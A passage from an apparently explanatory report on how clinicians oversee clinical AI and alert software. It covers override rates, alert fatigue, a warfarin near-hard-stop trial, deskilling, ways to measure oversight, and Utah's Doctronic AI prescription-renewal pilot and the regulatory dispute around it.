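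This trial is the strongest evidence in the group that less human checking can be compatible with safe care, but it tested only one kind of reduction. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the time saved came from skipping the second reading when the risk score allowed it. The prostate tool described earlier, by contrast, gives some patients a final result that no radiologist has seen. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the image, or show how often radiologists corrected the software.

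### Timing, cost and what each arrangement could detect

These studies differ in patients, tasks and outcomes, so readers can compare their designs but not their percentages.

| Arrangement | When a clinician checks | Clinician time | What the study could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | Before any advice reaches the patient | About 60% of a typed consultation | Weak drafts and harmful edits | Signs that only an examination would reveal |
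| AMIE in the clinic | Throughout the chat, and again at the appointment | One physician for each chat | Problems a supervisor recognised at the time | Rare dangers, and failures of the stop procedure |
| Mo | Within 15 minutes of each message, and at the end | Rating every message and writing to every patient | Messages the doctor thought poor | Errors the same doctor overlooked |
| AI Consult | During the visit, when the software raises a concern | Three extra minutes in one study, none in the other | Errors in the record, and treatment failures within 14 days | Facts nobody wrote down, and slower harm |
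| Swedish screening | Before the woman gets her result | 44% less reading | Cancers that both software and radiologists missed | Which part of the arrangement helped |

The g-AMIE physician could stop a mistake before the patient saw it and still needed less time than a consultation would take, so earlier checking did not always take longer. A service might reasonably have clinicians watch live for the first few hundred patients, to learn what goes wrong, and then switch to a less time-consuming form of review for the tasks that caused no trouble.

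The Swedish team had an advantage that most clinics lack, because a missed breast cancer is usually discovered within a few years. A bad answer in a chat may go undiscovered. If the patient recovers anyway or goes to another doctor, nobody at the service learns of the mistake, and the service's records contain only the errors that a supervisor noticed.

An independent second reading can help estimate how many poor messages supervisors miss. In Mo's case, another doctor who hadn't seen the first ratings could have reread the 1,217 messages that the supervising doctors had neither rated poor nor hidden. If 2% of those had turned out to be poor, the supervisors would have caught 48 poor messages and missed about 24, a catch rate of about two thirds. In a larger service, rereading a random sample of the unflagged messages would give a similar estimate with much less work.

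## Hospital records of overrides, alerts and skills

Hospitals have logged for decades how prescribers respond when software warns of an allergy, a drug interaction or an unsuitable dose. Most of these alerts use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the logs are the longest record of how clinicians treat computer advice in ordinary work. A prescriber can usually dismiss an alert with a click, whereas rejecting an AI draft means writing something else. Clinicians who dismiss most alerts and accept most drafts may just be taking the quickest way to finish the task in both cases.

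### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. It warns that false alarms can get clinicians into the habit of dismissing alerts, including the ones that matter. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts. It also cites a large academic health system where inpatient staff received 53,106 pop-up alerts a month and spent a total of about 71 hours on them. That is an average of just under five seconds per alert, which is enough time to recognise a familiar warning but not to open the chart and check it.

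These figures do not show whether the clinicians were wrong. To find out, somebody has to read the patient's record and judge each override. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) did this for outpatient prescribing in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Prescribers overrode about half of all alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and alerts about drugs for patients with poor kidney function at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. Per 1,000 alerts of each type, that comes to about 60 overrides judged inappropriate for allergies and almost 700 for kidney function.

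Prescribers who often override alerts may still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) sampled overrides of drug-interaction alerts from the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode most often. Reviewers judged about 68% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Sepsis alerts warn that a patient's infection may be turning life-threatening, and many are false. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which Bergman cites as a lesson in local testing, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The score crossed the alert threshold in 18% of stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 12% of those. A clinician who judged every alert perfectly would have dismissed 88% of them. The model also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and those misses don't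 appear in an override log because there was no alert to override. Epic has since revised the model.

A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor, that the clinicians are careless, or both. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for an agreed way to tell these apart. They say alert fatigue occurs when too many alerts, or irrelevant ones, lead clinicians to pay alerts less attention than good care requires. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one gave a definition that a researcher could apply, and it measured fatigue by the number of alerts. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, note that researchers usually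 infer fatigue from overrides and response times, which relies on an untested assumption.

The right remedy depends on why clinicians override alerts. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If clinicians dismiss every type about equally often, however relevant it is, fatigue is a likely explanation, and the hospital should make the alerts more specific. If clinicians mainly neglect one type, they may be underestimating the danger it warns of, and stating the severity more clearly could help more. Making that alert more specific could do harm, because the software might then fail to warn of a real danger.

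Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and adjusted for other causes. They say researchers still need to test this measure. It does not count a sensible override as a failure, but it can detect only a decline, so a ward that responded badly from the first day and never changed would show no fatigue.

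*When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) cites research by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerting. In some of these studies, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. Disabled alarms produce no overrides, so a hospital's override rate may improve even though its patients are less protected.

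### The near-hard stop on warfarin and an antibiotic

Hospitals can make warnings harder for clinicians to ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia medical centres between August 2006 and February 2007, and published the results in 2010. They chose the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

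Strom's team built an alert that Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop." It blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs, and the team deliberately made certifying inconvenient. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy. The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the usual safeguard. HCPLive describes that safeguard as an easily dismissed pop-up, while Penn Medicine describes it as a pharmacist's intervention.

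The trial produced 342 alerts, of which 194 were near-hard stops and 148 were ordinary alerts. The team counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 near-hard stops (57.2%) and 20 ordinary alerts (13.5%).

After about six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because the new alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine states that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people."

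At the comparison group's success rate, 194 alerts would have produced about 26 successes, so the near-hard stop added about 85, with one important delay for roughly every 21 extra successes. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of those patients would have bled, and the trial was not designed to count bleeds. Some patients also need both drugs. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 of its patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as in people with HIV.

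The near-hard stop had an override, and clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 stops. For the other patients, blocking the order did not settle what treatment they should have instead. As in the lisinopril renewal example, the design lacked a safe state. The software could have sent each blocked order to a named pharmacist with a time limit, and the pharmacist could have suggested another antibiotic or approved both drugs with extra blood tests. By 2010 the hospitals had adopted a similar process, in which an order for both drugs prompts a pharmacist to call and discuss whether to change the prescription. This shifts much of the work from the prescriber to the pharmacist, whose job is to resolve the problem.

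The ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the near-hard stop would so obviously work that giving half the clinicians only the usual safeguard would be unethical. If the hospitals had installed the alert without a trial, they might never have connected four scattered delays to it.

Such harm seems uncommon, or at least researchers seldom report it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that almost all the studies it reviewed reported better prescribing, and that most of those that measured patients' outcomes also reported better outcomes. One exception was an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery, after which more patients developed infections at the surgical site. As with the near-hard stop, the alert may have changed prescribing as its designers intended and still harmed some patients.

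### What hospitals monitor after launch

Strom's team found the delays because they were running a trial and looked for them. A hospital that installs an AI tool outside a trial has to arrange its own monitoring, often with little earlier evidence to rely on. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials, and only 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

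Published reports on clinical AI tools rarely describe what happens after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent," which the finding does not establish. A team that publishes its results a month after launch has little monitoring to describe, and a journal article about a model's accuracy may not mention a committee that reviews the model every quarter. Yesil also does not name the review, so it is hard to check what counted as a formal mechanism.

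Twelve studies are also too few to support a claim about hospitals in general. If the 12 were a random sample of deployments and every project with formal oversight had reported it, finding none would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%, by the same calculation as for the 100 Boston chats. If only half of the projects with oversight had reported it, the limit would rise to about 44%. The finding is still worrying, because even at 44% most deployments would lack formal oversight. Lunde's count is also uncertain, because a search can miss a trial whose record does not name the device.

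Hospitals that want to monitor a tool have little tested advice to follow. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) found 39 sources on monitoring. About a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline. Responsibility is often unclear as well. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the failure to assign duties such as monitoring and correction, or to carry them out consistently. The Epic sepsis model is one of Agyei's cases. Agyei stresses that the term does not mean a complete absence of law.

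Surveying hospitals would answer the question better than searching published papers again. Researchers could ask each hospital who is responsible for monitoring a given tool, when that person last reviewed its results, and what the hospital changed because of that review. A hospital that can only name the person responsible has assigned oversight but may not be carrying it out.

### Whether supervisors lose their skill

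Clinicians can only override or monitor a tool effectively if they can recognise a mistake without its help. AHRQ describes deskilling as a decline in a clinician's ability to do a task independently after prolonged reliance on automation. It also describes the "generation effect," in which people remember information better if they produced it themselves. A physician who lets software write the visit notes may therefore remember less about the patient and be less likely to notice a mistake in the next note.

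The best-known clinical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, doctors did colonoscopies with or without AI depending on the date. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, those from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

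Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so trainees who had never learned to work alone cannot explain the fall.

But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI. That was about 74% more than in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Doctors who used the AI in the second period found adenomas in about 25% of colonoscopies, also below the rate before its introduction. Since randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, the low figure suggests that workload or a different mix of patients explains part of the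 fall, though loss of skill could still account for the rest.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively when it was off, a habit that might be quicker to reverse. Comparing these results with results from the same months at centres that never introduced AI would separate these effects from changes in workload and patients. Following the doctors for a year or more would show whether their detection recovers, levels off or keeps falling.

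The study measured how well doctors work without AI, which is related to how well they supervise it but not the same. The software helps doctors catch the adenomas it marks, so a supervisor contributes mainly by finding the ones it misses. A doctor who has become less thorough will probably find fewer of those too, but a study would have to count the missed adenomas separately to show this. Deskilling also matters whenever the software is unavailable, as when a clinic switches off the renewal agent for an afternoon.

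Hospitals could check for lost skill by having each doctor do some examinations without AI, but the results for one person would be very uncertain. If a doctor found adenomas in 25 of 100 unaided examinations, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, which is larger than the fall in the Polish study. A department could pool its doctors' results to see a trend, but the patients in those examinations would miss any benefit the software brings.

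### Measures of oversight and how they mislead

Laboratory catch rates do not apply directly to a particular clinic, so a hospital has to measure its own oversight. Each measure in the table can look good even when supervision is poor.

| Measure | How it can mislead | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Clinicians may reject the right number of outputs but the wrong ones | Have reviewers judge a sample of overrides and acceptances |
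| Time spent per review | An open screen counts as review time even if the clinician is on the phone | Compare times for risky and routine outputs |
| Agreement on blinded re-review | Two clinicians may approve almost everything or share a blind spot | Correct for chance, and follow up what happened to the patients |
| Share of planted errors caught | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | Base them on mistakes the tool has made |
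| Performance without the tool | Patients and workload may change between periods | Compare with a department that does not use the tool |

Suppose a tool makes mistakes in 5% of its drafts. One physician corrects 70% of the mistakes and needlessly changes 2% of the correct drafts, and so overrides about 5.4% of all drafts. Another corrects only 20% of the mistakes and needlessly changes 4.6% of the correct drafts, and so also overrides about 5.4%. Both override rates are close to the tool's error rate, but the second physician leaves more than twice as many mistakes uncorrected and needlessly changes more of the correct drafts.

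The override rate becomes less informative once managers use it to judge people. Modi reports that in some organisations, clinicians feel more need to justify ignoring AI guidance than following it, especially if somebody monitors overrides. These clinicians may accept doubtful outputs to avoid questions, and the falling override rate will then look like growing trust in a good tool. Hospitals can reduce this effect by examining a sample of accepted outputs as closely as rejected ones.

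Average review time doesn't show how a physician divides that time among drafts. An average of one minute across 200 drafts could mean a minute for each, or ten seconds for 150 of them and three and a half minutes for the other 50. The second pattern is better if those 50 are the risky drafts, but worse if they are just the longest. Very short review times for dangerous drugs are a more useful warning sign than a low average.

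In a blinded re-review, a second clinician judges the same output without seeing the first one's decision. Simple agreement between them can be deceptively high. If two physicians each approve 95% of drafts at random without reading them, they will agree on (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 90.5% of drafts by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

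If the two physicians agree on 92% of drafts, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Even a high kappa would not prove that the physicians were right. In the lung pathology trial, most of the pathologists also got wrong the slides that the model got wrong, so a second pathologist would often have confirmed the mistake.

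Planted errors avoid this problem because the hospital knows the right answer in advance, but measuring the catch rate takes a fair number of them. If physicians catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either way takes about 80 planted errors. The hypothetical clinic with 200 outputs a day could plant that many in 40 working days, at two a day, without adding much to the physician's work. It should also plant some correct outputs, so that a physician who rejects everything suspicious does not get a perfect score.

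A physician who misses an error planted among real work will approve a dangerous order, so the clinic would need to use fictional patients and have the software block every planted order from reaching the pharmacy. Staff should know in general that the clinic runs such tests, since discovering a secret programme would damage their trust. Knowing about the tests may also make them more careful with real drafts, so the measured catch rate would apply only while the testing continues.

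## Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah's pilot uses an AI system built by the company Doctronic to assess requests to renew existing prescriptions. Under the state's contract, physicians are to check less of the system's work as the pilot advances.

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree with a professional regulator to relax a rule for one company for a limited time. Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement of this kind with the office and the Division of Professional Licensing in October 2025. The service went live in December (Deseret News, 2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

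In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, explains why a state might try using AI to renew prescriptions. Once a prescription has no refills left, usually only a licensed prescriber can renew it. Patients who cannot easily see one may run out of medicine, and those who ask by email give the prescriber unpaid work. Many prescriptions for chronic conditions also change little over time. Mello argues that the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than outright dismissal.

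### What the AI can renew

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a signed contract despite its title, sets out each step of a renewal. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. A chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses or tests. The AI then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It cannot start a drug or change a dose.

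The list has about 190 drugs. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover every drug that calls for periodic blood tests. The October list includes metformin for diabetes, levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and lisinopril, and physicians normally order such tests for patients taking any of the three.

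A patient with a potassium of 6.1 mmol/L could ask Doctronic to renew lisinopril. Surescripts would show when the pharmacy dispensed the tablets but not the blood test. Unless the patient knew the result and mentioned it, neither the AI nor a physician checking its work would have a reason to stop the renewal.

The office considered making access to the patient's medical record, or a free video visit, a condition of renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record why any decline. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude some of the people the service is meant to help. The office also pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, but conceded that missing records matter most in long-term treatment. An emergency refill also covers only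 the time until somebody reaches the prescriber, whereas a 90-day renewal can take the prescriber's place.

Some limits are hard stops. The software ends the request if it cannot match the patient to the prescription, and it is not allowed to renew drugs that are not on the list. The office reports on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that outside security testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops would keep controlled substances from being dispensed.

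Other cases reach a physician only if the AI identifies them as complex, or if the patient or pharmacist asks. In May 2026 the office proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, for example, the AI would ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures, and would refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit at about day 90.

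The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists two changes to the drug list: the removal of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and of butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. The page does not mention the proposed rules for apixaban, so it is unclear whether those rules are in force.

### The three phases

| Phase | Cases in the original agreement | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
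| 1 | First 250 patients | Reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews 5–10% of renewals each month |

Physicians also handle escalated cases in every phase. The largest change comes between Phases 1 and 2, when physicians go from approving renewals before release to reviewing them afterwards, so one who disagrees may be too late to stop the renewal.

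The state has since made Phase 1 longer. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because under the old rule easy allergy renewals could have helped end advance review for blood thinners. But 250 cases is still a small sample. By the calculation used for the Boston chats, 250 renewals without a dangerous mistake would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

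The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in Phase 1, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. Utah's later agreements are stricter. Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Two independent physicians must at first approve each prescription from Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses and treats mild acne. Nolla can apply for lighter review only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops.

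The newer rules for treatment pilots such as Nolla's also require that a severe adverse event pause the AI's independent work and return every case to physician review. Doctronic's original agreement lets the state demand a plan or end the pilot, but has no automatic return to Phase 1.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

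A second review produced a higher figure, 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician looked at the cases in which the first had asked for more information. The 97% counts every case in which either physician found the renewal appropriate. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
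|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

A second review of this kind can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the 655 approved cases. The 91% is therefore the fairer measure of how often physicians agreed with recommendations to renew. It is well below the 98% the state requires of Legion, though the two companies handle different drugs and may count agreement differently.

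It is also lower than the figure of more than 99% that a state spokesperson gave at the launch, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). That figure probably came from a study in Doctronic's application that compared treatment plans for 500 urgent-care visits, which is a different task from renewing a long-term drug.

In Phase 2, the 65 renewals per 1,000 that a physician initially questioned would go to the pharmacy before anyone could ask for a missing test. In Phase 3, a random sample of 5–10% would catch only about three to seven of them. Most of the 65 may be harmless. The office's early update, about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most.

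Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval around 91% would be about 84% to 96%. With 250 renewals, it would be about 87% to 94%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been conscientious, but their employer needs good results to advance. The state has begun an independent evaluation, but its FAQ page included no findings as of 25 November 2026.

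Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. The office says it is in no hurry for that change. It could help patients who wait unnecessarily for a physician, but it would make the earlier agreement rates a poor guide to the new version.

### What agreement shows about safety

*Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah slide deck for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The slides give no figures, but the five-month results make this plausible. Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician questioned nine, and the second also questioned about three of those nine. If the second physician had read all 100 and also questioned nine of them, about six would have been renewals the first had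 approved. The two physicians would then have disagreed on about 12 cases and agreed on about 88, close to the 91 on which the first agreed with the AI.

This result is useful because it suggests that, given the same information, the AI usually makes a decision that a physician might also make. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.27 in this example. The match between the two rates may therefore be due as much to disagreement among physicians as to the AI's skill.

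Agreement also cannot reveal a mistake caused by missing information. The physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered, so they could all approve lisinopril for the patient with high potassium. They were also reviewing the AI's recommendation, not deciding independently. In a letter to the Medical Licensing Board, the American College of Physicians (2026) warned of automation bias and argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to work independently. It wants evaluators to look for missed clinical problems, medication errors, wrong approvals and denials, and worse results for underserved patients.

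The independent evaluators could test for both problems by getting full medical records for a random sample of patients and asking outside physicians to decide each renewal without seeing the AI's answer. They could also follow the same patients for some months to see whether the renewals led to harm. To measure benefit, the state would also need to know how many patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine. About three months in, the office had only anecdotes about benefits such as the convenience of a service that works at night and in several languages.

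### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment to adjust doses, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, they said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

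The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They also reminded the members that the Board's role is advisory, and suggested that the Board had sidestepped the open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting.

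The state's answer is reasonable for Phase 1, provided the reviewing physicians have the time and information to catch mistakes. It does not settle the Board's main concern, because the later phases are designed to let renewals reach patients without that review. The state could have consulted the Board in the roughly ten weeks between signing the agreement and announcing it. Alan Smith, who chairs the Board but was speaking personally, described the state's attitude in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don’t have a say in it." The Board and the office have since formed a joint working group.

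Accountability was also a problem. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. According to its current FAQ page, companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have insurance or insure themselves, and each prescription carries a licensed physician's name.

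However, the original agreement also protects that physician. The licensing division promises not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber while relying on the AI, if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients can still sue, but the supervision model depends on an accountable senior, and the regulator has agreed in advance not to enforce part of that accountability.

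### Models for permanent rules

The slides for the Board list four long-term approaches that the state is considering:

| Model | How it would work | What it would add to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | AI works under a physician's collaboration and oversight | A lasting relationship with a supervisor |
| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division enforces the rules | A licence that the state could presumably suspend or revoke |
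| Clinical trial framework | Structured, monitored trials provide the evidence | Potentially, a comparison with ordinary renewals |
| AI lifecycle management | Regulators watch for harm, bias and changes in performance throughout the tool's use | Checks that continue after an update |

The state could combine these models, for instance by requiring a trial before a licence and monitoring afterwards. The "digital residency" is close to the supervised practice in the licensing proposals described earlier, and the Doctronic pilot is already a rough version of it. A residency can protect patients only if a tool can fail it. The pilot leaves the decision to pass or fail the tool to the office, with no published pass mark, and it is unclear from the slides who would set one.

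### Status in November 2026

The pilot was still in Phase 1 in August 2026, when Fierce Healthcare published the latest clear report of its phase. A month earlier, the company had told the Associated Press that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The original agreement ran until October 2026, and the office says any continuation requires a decision. On 25 November, the office's FAQ page still listed Doctronic among the refill pilots and still gave October as the end date, with no mention of an extension or a move to Phase 2.

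Utah expanded the programme in October, approving three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Acne care goes further than renewal because the AI chooses a treatment for a patient whom no clinician may yet have examined for the condition. Mello had warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI tends to lead quickly to a much larger role than anyone first envisioned.

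## What clinicians, patients and incident reports say about overriding AI

A nurse who rejects an alert may have to argue with a colleague, write a justification, and answer for the result if the alert was right. An override log records the rejection but not these burdens. Most of the evidence about them comes from interviews, surveys, mock trials and reports of single incidents.

### Supervisory degradation

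In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) describes 40 interviews with 35 people involved in AI in the English health system, held between August 2019 and August 2021. Macrae uses "supervisory degradation" to mean inadequate organisational support for the work of supervising automated systems. Unlike deskilling, this can affect a fully skilled clinician, for example on a ward that allows no time for checking.

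The interviewees asked for three kinds of support. A clinician wanted training in how to "read an AI" to be as basic as training in reading X-rays. A patient representative wanted clinicians to be able to override an output or add information to it. The representative had a condition so unusual that a consultant with decades of experience had never seen a case, and doubted that an algorithm would do better. A third participant wanted hospitals to recognise that supervising a system is a different skill from using a device, and suggested a new role of "AI nurse" to do the supervising.

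The interviewees considered human oversight of AI essential, but some worried about work that demands constant vigilance, such as checking every area that software highlights on a chest X-ray. They saw more promise in AI that checks people's readings in the background to support their attention. One manager wanted AI to look for human errors, which is roughly what Penda's AI Consult later did.

The study is more useful for identifying the problem than for estimating how common it is. Seventeen of the 35 participants were regulators and only six were clinicians, and the interviews took place before hospitals began using language models widely. Many participants described what they feared might happen.

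### Nurses who disagree with an alert

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a disagreement in a Nevada emergency department. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

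Hart could recognise the risk and was willing to refuse, but refusing left the patient with dangerously low blood pressure and no treatment. Only a prescriber could make the patient safe, and the physician happened to be within earshot. The account is Hart's, and we can't tell from it what the fluids would have done. The hospital declined to comment on the case but said its AI supports the judgement of its staff.

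Senator Ed Markey told a Senate hearing that health workers had described nurses who needed someone else's approval to override clinical software, MeriTalk reports. There is a reasonable case for involving a doctor in choosing another treatment, but a weaker one for requiring approval to hold off a treatment that looks dangerous. A hospital could let any nurse pause an AI-prompted treatment and require a prescriber to respond within a few minutes, depending on how urgent the treatment is.

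A nurse can also be free to disagree with an alert but not to ignore it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are far more accurate than those of the Epic sepsis model tested in Michigan. Mitchell's complaint is mainly about time, which better accuracy would only partly address. Mitchell's employer, Kaiser Permanente, says care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its tools.

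In 2023 UC Davis Health began using BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, in a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found its alerts vague and often found nothing wrong when she followed them up. Managers had told nurses that the device could help detect a stroke caused by bleeding in the brain early, but Beebe points out that the signs it measured change late in that kind of stroke. She felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. After about a year the hospital decided not to adopt the device, because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

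### Contracts and laws that protect an override

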